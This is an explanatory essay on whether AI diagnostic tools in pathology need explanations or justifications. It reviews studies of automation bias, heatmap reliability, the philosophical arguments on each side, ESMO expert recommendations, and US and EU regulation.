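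The pathologists still missed carcinoma in 35 of 312 readings. The model was also wrong in 19 of these, all on the same six slides. In five of the 19, the pathologist had found the carcinoma without AI. The model had marked its diagnosis as low-confidence on all six slides, but less experienced pathologists followed it anyway. In 15 other readings, the model correctly reported carcinoma but the pathologist chose a less serious diagnosis, so rejecting correct diagnoses caused nearly as many misses as the model's errors could have.

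Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues suggest making low confidence more prominent, perhaps with a pop-up alert. This would help only with low-confidence errors. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study, one of the AI's wrong diagnoses had a confidence of 99.3%.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) studied automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice without checking it properly. They asked 28 pathology staff, 25 of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 images. Laboratories need this figure because genetic tests can miss a mutation if a sample contains too little tumour. Two weeks later, the participants repeated the task with an AI estimate, marks on the cells the AI had detected and typical examples of each cell type. Half the images in each round came with a ten-second countdown.

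The AI reduced the average error in participants' estimates from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But the practical question was whether a sample had reached the 25% needed for one kind of genetic test. Participants changed their answer to that question to match the AI's 67 times, 29 times from wrong to right and 38 times from right to wrong.

Rosbach and colleagues report an automation bias rate of 7% (38 of 560 assisted estimates). This rate understates the risk when the AI is wrong, because the 560 include many estimates for which its advice was right. But nobody repeated the task without AI, so some of the 38 changes may be ordinary variation between two attempts.

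There were 19 of these harmful switches with the countdown and 19 without it. But with the countdown, the average error in those cases rose from 19.4 to 27.8 points, and participants generally moved closer to the AI's estimates. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) noted in an earlier report on the experiment that real time pressure comes from the number of cases waiting, so a countdown may not reproduce it well.

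More experienced participants relied less on the AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammography experiment that found the same pattern among 27 radiologists, who received suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were always right, to build trust, so the effect is probably smaller in ordinary practice.

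### What pathologists want and what they misread

*The Explainability Paradox*, by Evans, Retzlaff and colleagues (2022), examined how people who work in pathology respond to different explanations. Its questionnaire had 25 respondents, including 12 consultants and four pathologists in training, according to *Explainable AI*, a set of lecture slides from Masaryk University.

ecosyste.ms' *xai-in-digital-pathology* describes a questionnaire that presented seven explanations for the same kind of AI result, a count of cells stained for Ki-67, a protein found in dividing cells. The explanations included heatmaps, scores for named features, typical examples, counterfactual images and a display of the cells for which the model's output was least certain. Respondents rated how understandable, informative and useful each one was.

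The review *Explainability and causability in digital pathology* (Plass, Kargl and colleagues, 2023) draws two lessons from the study, with which it shares several authors. The first is that pathologists should be able to request an explanation when they need one and ask "why" and "what if" questions, rather than receive a fixed picture. The second is that an ambiguous explanation can encourage confirmation bias.

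A pathologist who thinks a nucleus is stained may take a bright spot over it on a heatmap as proof that the model responded to the stain, when it may have responded to the nucleus's size. Plass and colleagues add that users rarely know enough about the method behind their heatmap to judge its limits.

Asking people which explanations they like does not reveal these mistakes. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) surveyed 33 physicians, 88% of whom agreed that it is important for AI to explain a diagnosis. The physicians preferred a box around the relevant area combined with a written report, which they rated best for understandability, completeness, speed and applicability. Yet across all methods tested, half of the participants trusted false diagnoses.

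### Counting rejected errors

Trust and satisfaction are poor measures of whether explanations help pathologists catch errors, because an explanation that made every output look convincing would score well on both. Speed is also a poor measure, since the fastest way to use an AI system is to accept everything it reports. Agreement between pathologists can mislead too, because it rises when they all adopt the same wrong answer.

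A better test measures how often people reject an AI system's wrong outputs and how often they reject its correct ones, both with and without the explanation.

| Invented example | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs rejected | 10 of 50 (20%) | 20 of 50 (40%) |
| Right outputs rejected | 19 of 950 (2%) | 38 of 950 (4%) |

The explanation doubles the number of errors caught, but it also leads pathologists to reject 19 more right answers. It is worth using only if accepting a wrong output does at least 1.9 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That may well be true if the wrong outputs are missed cancers and a rejection only leads to a second opinion. A study that counted only the errors caught would miss the additional right answers rejected, and could favour an explanation that simply made pathologists suspicious of everything.

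To calculate both rates, researchers need to know what each person would have answered without the AI. In *iSight* (2026), eight pathologists each assessed 200 stained images, then saw the AI's answers and chose whether to revise their own, so the study recorded every change.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives enough figures to estimate both rates for pathologists using AI. Eight pathologists each read 658 cases with and without AI, for 5,264 pairs of readings. With AI, accuracy rose from 83.2% to 91.7%, confidence rose from 8.3 to 9.1 out of 10, and median reading time fell from 95 to 76 seconds.

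The AI was wrong in 120 of the assisted readings, and the pathologist gave the same wrong answer in 93 of them. The pathologists therefore rejected only 22.5% of wrong outputs. But the pathologist had been right without AI in only 12 of those 93 readings, and had probably been wrong without it in most of the others.

Pathologists in this trial rejected the AI's right answers more often than they accepted its wrong ones. The AI was right in 97.7% of readings, while the pathologists using it were right in 91.7%, so they must have rejected a right answer more than 300 times, or in about 6% of the readings where the AI was right. They would have been more accurate on these cases if they had accepted every output. It would be risky for a hospital to adopt that rule, because the 120 wrong outputs came from only 15 cases, each read by eight people, and the AI could do worse elsewhere.

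### When explanations do help

These figures support an argument for explanations. If pathologists often reject right answers, explanations that persuade them to accept more of those answers could prevent many errors, even if they never helped pathologists catch a wrong one.

Some evidence suggests that explanations can help catch errors. In Jabbour's experiment, the standard model raised accuracy by 4.4 points with heatmaps and 2.9 without them, but the difference is small and uncertain. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* also reports a benefit from explanations, but the researchers used only cases in which the AI's advice was right. They acknowledge that wrong advice could have different effects. If explanations make the AI's advice more persuasive when it is right, they may also do so when it is wrong.

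The best evidence that an explanation can reduce over-reliance comes from *Fool Me Once?* (2024), in which 85 healthcare practitioners assessed chest X-rays with an AI's help. Written explanations led them to rely on the AI too much, but adding a heatmap reduced this effect, possibly because a fluent sentence about the left lung is less convincing when the heatmap highlights the right lung. A reader can notice such a contradiction without knowing how the model works.

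### What a pathologist can check in seconds

Pathologists are most likely to catch an error when an explanation contains a claim they can quickly compare with the tissue. For a Ki-67 count, Plass and colleagues recommend that the software mark each tumour nucleus as positive or negative and calculate the percentage from those marks. A pathologist can then see a misclassified cell and correct it with a click.

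| Explanation | Quick check on the slide | What needs a new test |
|---|---|---|
| Marks on counted cells | Are the marks on the right cells? | Whether the software is accurate on other slides |
| Named feature at a marked place | Does this gland have several holes? | Whether the feature affected the diagnosis |
| Heatmap | Is there suspicious tissue here? | Whether removing the tissue changes the output |
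| Written reasoning | Are the described features present? | Whether editing the text or changing the image changes the answer |
| Counterfactual image | Does the change resemble the disease? | Whether the model uses the same feature in real tissue |
| Confidence score | None | How often past answers with that score were right |

The quick checks work better for positive findings than for negative ones. A pathologist can check a reported carcinoma by looking at the place the model marked, but has to search the whole slide to confirm that there is none. In the larynx study, the model wrongly classified three slides as carcinoma, and the pathologists corrected all three, even though two had high confidence scores. The errors they failed to catch were carcinomas that the model had missed. This difference is what one would expect, but three slides are too few to establish a pattern.

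None of these checks covers where the tissue came from. In *The Most Important AI Skill?*, the pathologist Chatzistamou (2026) imagines an algorithm that correctly finds metastatic carcinoma in a lymph node, but the surgeon calls three days later because the node came from the wrong part of the body.

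## Whether a justification should be required

Explanations have so far done little to help pathologists catch wrong diagnoses, so hospitals have reason to question their value. Some ethicists and clinicians think hospitals should not require them if the system has proved accurate. Others think no surgeon should remove an organ based on a result that nobody can account for. Both sides tend to treat explanation and justification as the same thing, but several of their arguments apply to only one.

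### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still prescribe lithium for mood disorders without being sure how it works. The evidence for both drugs is that patients get better. Patients have also been harmed by treatments based on convincing theories. For example, surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would keep breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed the theory was wrong.

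Those who draw on this history conclude that a developer should prove a system's accuracy at one stated task, and that hospitals should use it only for that task. Patients could die if requiring explanations led hospitals to choose a less accurate model. In *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) respond to the charge that preferring explainable models is a "lethal prejudice". They argue that patients benefit only from what clinicians do with a system's output, so preferring the most accurate model could be just as lethal if clinicians misread or ignore its output. In the lung pathology trial by Guo and colleagues, pathologists using the AI were less accurate than the AI alone, though nobody has shown that explanations would recover the lost accuracy.

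The comparison with drugs also has weaknesses. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, note that aspirin works the same way every year, while many algorithms change as they receive new data. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, instead compare AI with X-ray machines, which only trained specialists may operate because the machines can fail in ways the operator has to control.

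Even a drug with an unknown mechanism comes with a list of people who should not take it, and a doctor checks the patient against that list. The equivalent for a slide classifier would be a list of the kinds of slides it should not be used on, such as those with folds or foreign tissue, and a check of each slide against that list. Doing this does not require understanding the network. The history of aspirin therefore supports using a model without an explanation, but not accepting a diagnosis without a justification.

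### False reassurance about one patient

A second argument is that explanations can mislead. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that existing methods are unlikely to produce trust or reduce bias in decisions about individual patients. They caution against requiring explanations and recommend thorough validation instead, inside and outside the hospital that built the model. They see explanations as useful for studying how a model behaves in general, but with a single patient, users often cannot tell whether an explanation is sensible and have to rely on intuition. The heatmap that highlighted an atypical breast lesion would have misled a pathologist in this way, because deleting the lesion did not lower the score.

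Cinà and colleagues answer that the objection applies mostly to images. If a model that uses health records bases its prediction on a patient's blood glucose, a doctor knows what glucose means and can judge whether the prediction makes sense, whereas a single pixel has no such meaning. When a heatmap highlights a kidney, the reader recognises a kidney but cannot know that the model identified it as one. This is a good defence of explainable AI in general, but the objection still applies to heatmaps of slides. The defence works better for explanations based on features a pathologist can count, such as marked nuclei.

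Their other reply is that developers can use both validation and explanation. They argue that models should be validated in any case, and that an explanation can help developers discard an implausible model before they spend years on a trial. Ghassemi and colleagues accept the use of explanations to study a model's general behaviour, so the two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. They still disagree about whether each pathologist should see an explanation with each case.

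Innani and colleagues take what they call a middle position. They want stronger evidence of explainability for high-risk tasks, such as predicting whether a patient will respond to a treatment, but do not consider it strictly necessary for every task. They think other kinds of validation may be enough when a pathologist can inspect the output directly, as with an outline of a gland.

### Models that people can read

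In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that high-stakes decisions should not depend on black boxes. She reasoned that an explanation added afterwards cannot match the model in every case, because an explanation that did would be the model itself. The explanation must therefore be wrong some of the time, and the user does not know when. She proposes instead building models that people can follow, which she thinks are often just as accurate.

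A well-known medical example shows why requiring a justification appeals to people. Rich Caruana and colleagues studied models that predicted which pneumonia patients would die, and found that patients with asthma appeared to be at lower risk than others. This was because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care, which lowered their death rate. Using such a model to decide who could go home would have put these patients in danger. Caruana's team preferred a model whose weights they could read and correct, even though a neural network was more accurate. Critics of explainability reply that the prediction was accurate for patients who received the usual care, and that the mistake would have been to use it for a decision it was never tested on.

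In pathology, Rudin's proposal suits some tasks much better than others. GleasonXAI derived prostate cancer patterns from named features without losing accuracy, although a neural network still identified the features. For gene mutations, nobody has the full list of visible features needed to build a readable model. Applying the proposal strictly would therefore exclude most slide-based mutation tests, including any that would be useful for choosing which patients get genetic testing first.

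In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) object to the demand for transparency on different grounds. They argue that if a second program shows what a black box is doing, the user has to trust the second program, which may be just as opaque, so transparency only moves the problem. This is a fair criticism of untested heatmaps, but it does not apply to Rudin's proposal, which has no second program. They also overlook that an explanation can be tested, as researchers do when they delete highlighted tissue and rerun the model.

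### Trust in a reliable process

Durán and Jongsma put their trust in reliability instead. Under their view, computational reliabilism, a doctor may believe a system's result if the system produces trustworthy results most of the time. Four kinds of evidence can establish this:

- developers have checked the program against known solutions and experimental data;
- its results do not depend on some quirk of how they built the model;
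- similar systems have a record of success or failure;
- experts have evaluated it.

They then add transparency as another indicator, which makes their position less clear. Véliz and colleagues point out that the paper describes transparency as unnecessary in one place and as necessary but insufficient in another.

Durán and Jongsma emphasise that their view has a limit, because a doctor can be justified in believing a result without being justified in acting on it. For example, two doctors might both accept an algorithm's warning that a premature baby is at risk of infection. Both put safety first, but one gives antibiotics immediately and the other waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects.

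Véliz and colleagues doubt that believing and acting can be fully separated. A black box that recommends chemotherapy may contain a judgement about how much suffering a longer life is worth, and neither doctor nor patient can find it. A slide classifier contains a simpler judgement, because someone had to weigh missed cancers against false alarms when choosing the score above which it reports cancer. A developer can publish this threshold and the reasons for it without explaining the network.

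A reliable model can also become unreliable over time. Véliz and colleagues imagine a model that has learned to expect severe cancer in patients who live near a toxic factory. Five years later the factory closes and the risk falls, but the model may keep overstating the severity of cancer in that area. Some patients then have unnecessary operations, and nobody notices because their recovery looks like successful treatment. In their view, only randomised trials would reveal this. A pathology laboratory faces a more ordinary version of the problem whenever it replaces a scanner or changes its stain.

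### When the average does not fit the slide

Suppose a classifier is right on 98% of slides. A surgeon who knows this knows how often the classifier is wrong, but not whether it is wrong about the slide on the screen. In the invented example below, 20 of 1,000 slides contain tissue from another patient.

| Invented example | Correct diagnoses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All slides | 980 of 1,000 | 98% |
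| Slides without foreign tissue | 974 of 980 | 99.4% |
| Slides with foreign tissue | 6 of 20 | 30% |

For someone who knows nothing else about the slide, 98% is the right figure. But if a pathologist counts four pieces of tissue and the specimen description lists three, the pathologist has a reason to think that this slide belongs in the last row. It would then be a mistake to keep quoting 98% for this slide, no matter how carefully the developer measured it.

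A defender of reliability can accept all this and ask for more detailed statistics. If developers published accuracy separately for slides with folds, rare tumours or foreign tissue, doctors could use the figure that fits the case. That would be an improvement, and it would also expose models that depend on a confounder such as tumour grade, but someone would still have to notice which group the slide is in.

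In the example, finding all 20 contaminated slides and sending them to a pathologist would cut the classifier's errors from 20 to 6, even though the classifier itself would be no more accurate or easier to understand. A better heatmap would not have the same effect, because the model may have responded to the foreign cells. The problem with averages is therefore a strong argument for checking the specimen, but a much weaker one for explaining the model.

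### Whether machines face a stricter standard

Doctors also reach conclusions before they can give reasons for them, as the lymph node experts who worked on PATHFINDER did. Doctors use MRI scanners without being able to describe everything that happens inside the machines, and remain responsible for how they use them. Durán and Jongsma cite the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues, who argue that it is wrong to expect more transparency from AI than from people.

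This objection is sound against a demand for a complete account of a model's internal workings. Nobody can give such an account of a pathologist's brain, and hospitals do not ask for one. They do ask a pathologist to point to the tissue, measure the lesion, accept a second opinion and have a doubtful slide remade. Asking the same of an AI system, or of the laboratory that uses it, applies the standard that pathologists are already held to.

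There are also reasons to ask more of software than of pathologists in some respects. If one pathologist has a blind spot, a colleague may not share it, whereas every hospital that uses the same model gets the same errors. A pathologist who sees bladder tissue on a prostate slide will probably recognise it without having prepared for that case, while most classifiers will still return a score. A pathologist can also be held accountable for a diagnosis, whereas *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer*, a review, describes legal responsibility for harm from AI-supported diagnoses as unresolved.

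Explanations written for doctors may not meet patients' needs either. In *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, Ploug and Holm (2025) argue that current concepts of explainability cannot accommodate patients' interests. A woman deciding about breast surgery may care less about which tiles had high weights than about how often such diagnoses are wrong and whether another test could settle hers.

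### What the ESMO experts asked for

To turn this debate into recommendations, the European Society for Medical Oncology (ESMO) asked 37 experts, including oncologists, pathologists, computer scientists, ethicists and a patient advocate, what an AI-based biomarker needs before doctors use it. The experts voted anonymously in several rounds, and consensus required agreement by at least three quarters. Aldea, Salto-Tellez and colleagues first published the results online in November 2025, in *ESMO basic requirements for AI-based biomarkers in oncology (EBAI)*.

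The panel considered three things essential: a sound reference standard to compare the AI with, good performance, and consistent results across laboratories, scanners and patient groups. It recommended checking for fairness but decided that explainability "may not be mandatory".

The amount of evidence depends on what the AI does.

| Type of biomarker | Example | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Measures a known marker from the usual data | Percentage of cells stained for a protein | Comparison with at least two experts who do not see the AI's results |
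| Predicts a known marker from other data | A gene mutation from an ordinary slide | Comparison with the standard test |
| Predicts the course of the disease | Risk that cancer will return | Good retrospective data from trials or routine care |
| Predicts response to a new treatment | Benefit from a new drug | A prospective clinical trial |

The second row covers the mutation predictors that are prone to shortcuts. The panel wants laboratories to confirm a negative result with the standard test unless the AI has proved at least as good as that test. Even for an AI accurate enough to replace the molecular test, 28.6% of the experts would have recommended confirming its result before treatment.

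Although explanations are optional, Aldea and colleagues recommend experiments to check whether a model has learned a shortcut. Developers can randomise the model's parameters to see whether its heatmaps change, remove relevant tissue to see whether performance falls, add artificial stains or blur, and check that the highlighted areas make anatomical sense. This is a sensible use of explanations because developers can run the tests once on many slides, and no pathologist has to interpret a heatmap in a hurry.

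The list would still miss some important faults. A model that detects tumour grade instead of a mutation could pass both the tissue-removal test and the check on highlighted areas. The extra measures suggested for this type of biomarker include results split by specimen type and site, but not by grade, even though splitting by grade would expose the fault.

A policy that relies on validation instead of explanation also needs developers to carry out the validation. Aldea and colleagues cite a finding that more than 40% of the AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lacked clinical validation data in 2024. Under such a policy, patients diagnosed using a device without these data would have neither an explanation nor evidence of clinical validation.

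### United States: reviewing the basis of a recommendation

American law has something close to a right to reasons, but it does not apply to software that reads slides. Congress exempted decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions, which FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets. The software must not analyse medical images or similar signals. It must work with medical information such as reports and test results, and it must support a health professional's decision without replacing it. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely mainly on the software.

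The FDA counts pathology images as medical images. A slide classifier therefore fails the first condition and remains a regulated device, no matter how well it justifies its diagnoses. The CAP also expects most predictive AI in pathology to stay under FDA oversight.

FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against software that turns a radiologist's written findings into a proposed summary for a radiology or pathology report, with a diagnosis based on clinical guidelines, for a professional to review and finalise. If the same software produced the findings from the image, it would be a device. PATHFINDER worked from features that a pathologist had entered, so it might receive the lighter regulatory treatment if someone built it today, but an agent that reads slides would not.

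FDA suggests explaining the "basis" of a recommendation with a plain-language account of how developers built and tested the algorithm, which data they used and how well it performed. Most of this concerns the system in general, so a doctor could read all of it without learning why a particular patient received a particular result. But FDA also wants the software to report relevant facts about the individual patient, including missing, corrupted or unexpected input. This information comes closer than any heatmap to showing why a particular result might not be trustworthy.

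Slide software has to meet the rules for devices instead. For algorithms that help pathologists find suspicious areas, the FDA chose class II, its middle risk category. According to CAP, such a device must come with a description of situations in which it may fail, such as poor image quality or certain groups of patients. This description is like a drug's list of contraindications, but the pathologist still has to recognise when one of those situations arises.

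Few products have been through this process. Innolitics' *AI/ML in Digital Pathology and the Software-as-an-IVD Paradigm* (2026) counts 51 AI devices that FDA had authorised in pathology-related fields by April 2026, only seven of which analyse whole-slide images. Innolitics' *AI in the Pathology Lab* (2026) examines four slide products. All four are meant to support pathologists rather than replace them, and FDA cleared them for use with the same model of scanner. That restriction addresses the worry that a model reliable in one setting may fail in another.

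### European Union: information for hospitals, not patients

The EU regulates diagnostic software under its rules for medical devices and laboratory tests, and its AI Act adds other duties. The Act treats AI in a medical device as high-risk if an independent body must assess the device before sale. Most software that diagnoses cancer from slides falls into this category. Aldea and colleagues place even programs that only measure known cancer markers in class C, the second-highest risk class for laboratory tests, and class C tests require such an assessment.

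| Provision | What it requires | Does it reach slide-reading devices? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | Hospitals must receive enough information to interpret the output, including accuracy and known risks | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 14 | People must be able to oversee the system, understand its limits and override it | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A person affected by certain decisions can ask for an explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision | Generally no |
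| General Data Protection Regulation, Article 22 | People have a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing | Only if no person makes the decision |

Article 86, which a patient might want to rely on, does not cover ordinary diagnostic devices. It applies to a separate list of high-risk uses, including hiring, credit scoring and emergency triage. Articles 13 and 14 do apply to diagnostic devices, but they do not specify what form an explanation should take. Article 14 also requires that the people overseeing a system be able to stay aware of automation bias, which a heatmap could make worse.

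None of these duties for high-risk devices is in force yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as diagnostic devices, and to 2 December 2027 for the uses on the separate list.

Article 22 has limited effect here because a pathologist normally signs the report. Aldea and colleagues also cite the ethics committee of the German Medical Association, which wants patients to give explicit consent if AI replaces a physician's judgement, unless a clinician performs a plausibility check. A plausible but unfaithful explanation could easily pass that check.

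### What Paige Prostate shows a pathologist

In September 2021, the FDA authorised Paige Prostate, the first AI product it allowed for detecting prostate cancer in biopsies. After the pathologist reads the slide, the software identifies the area most likely to contain cancer so that the pathologist can look again if the first reading missed it, according to the FDA announcement quoted in RAPS's *FDA OKs new pathology AI software, launches AI-enabled device database*.

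This output shows the pathologist where to look but does not name a feature, such as fused glands, as a reason. The pathologist can check the area in seconds, and if it contains cancer, they have a justification that does not depend on the software. A negative result does not give the pathologist an area to check.

The main evidence for Paige Prostate was a study in which 16 pathologists read 527 slides, 171 of them with cancer, both with and without it. With the software, they detected cancer on individual slides 7.3 percentage points more often on average, and their readings of benign slides did not get worse. The study did not measure the effect on patients' final diagnoses, which usually depend on several biopsies.

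Hospitals can learn more from the review FDA publishes for each product, but they may have to wait for it. Discoveries in Health Policy's *Understanding FDA Regulatory Documents for Digital Pathology* (2026) puts the delay at 2 to 12 months after the decision, and the company can announce its product in the meantime.

The FDA acknowledged that Paige Prostate could miss cancers and raise false alarms. It relied on the pathologist to limit the harm by considering the patient's history and ordering further tests where necessary. Those steps could also reveal a stray fragment of tissue or a swapped sample.
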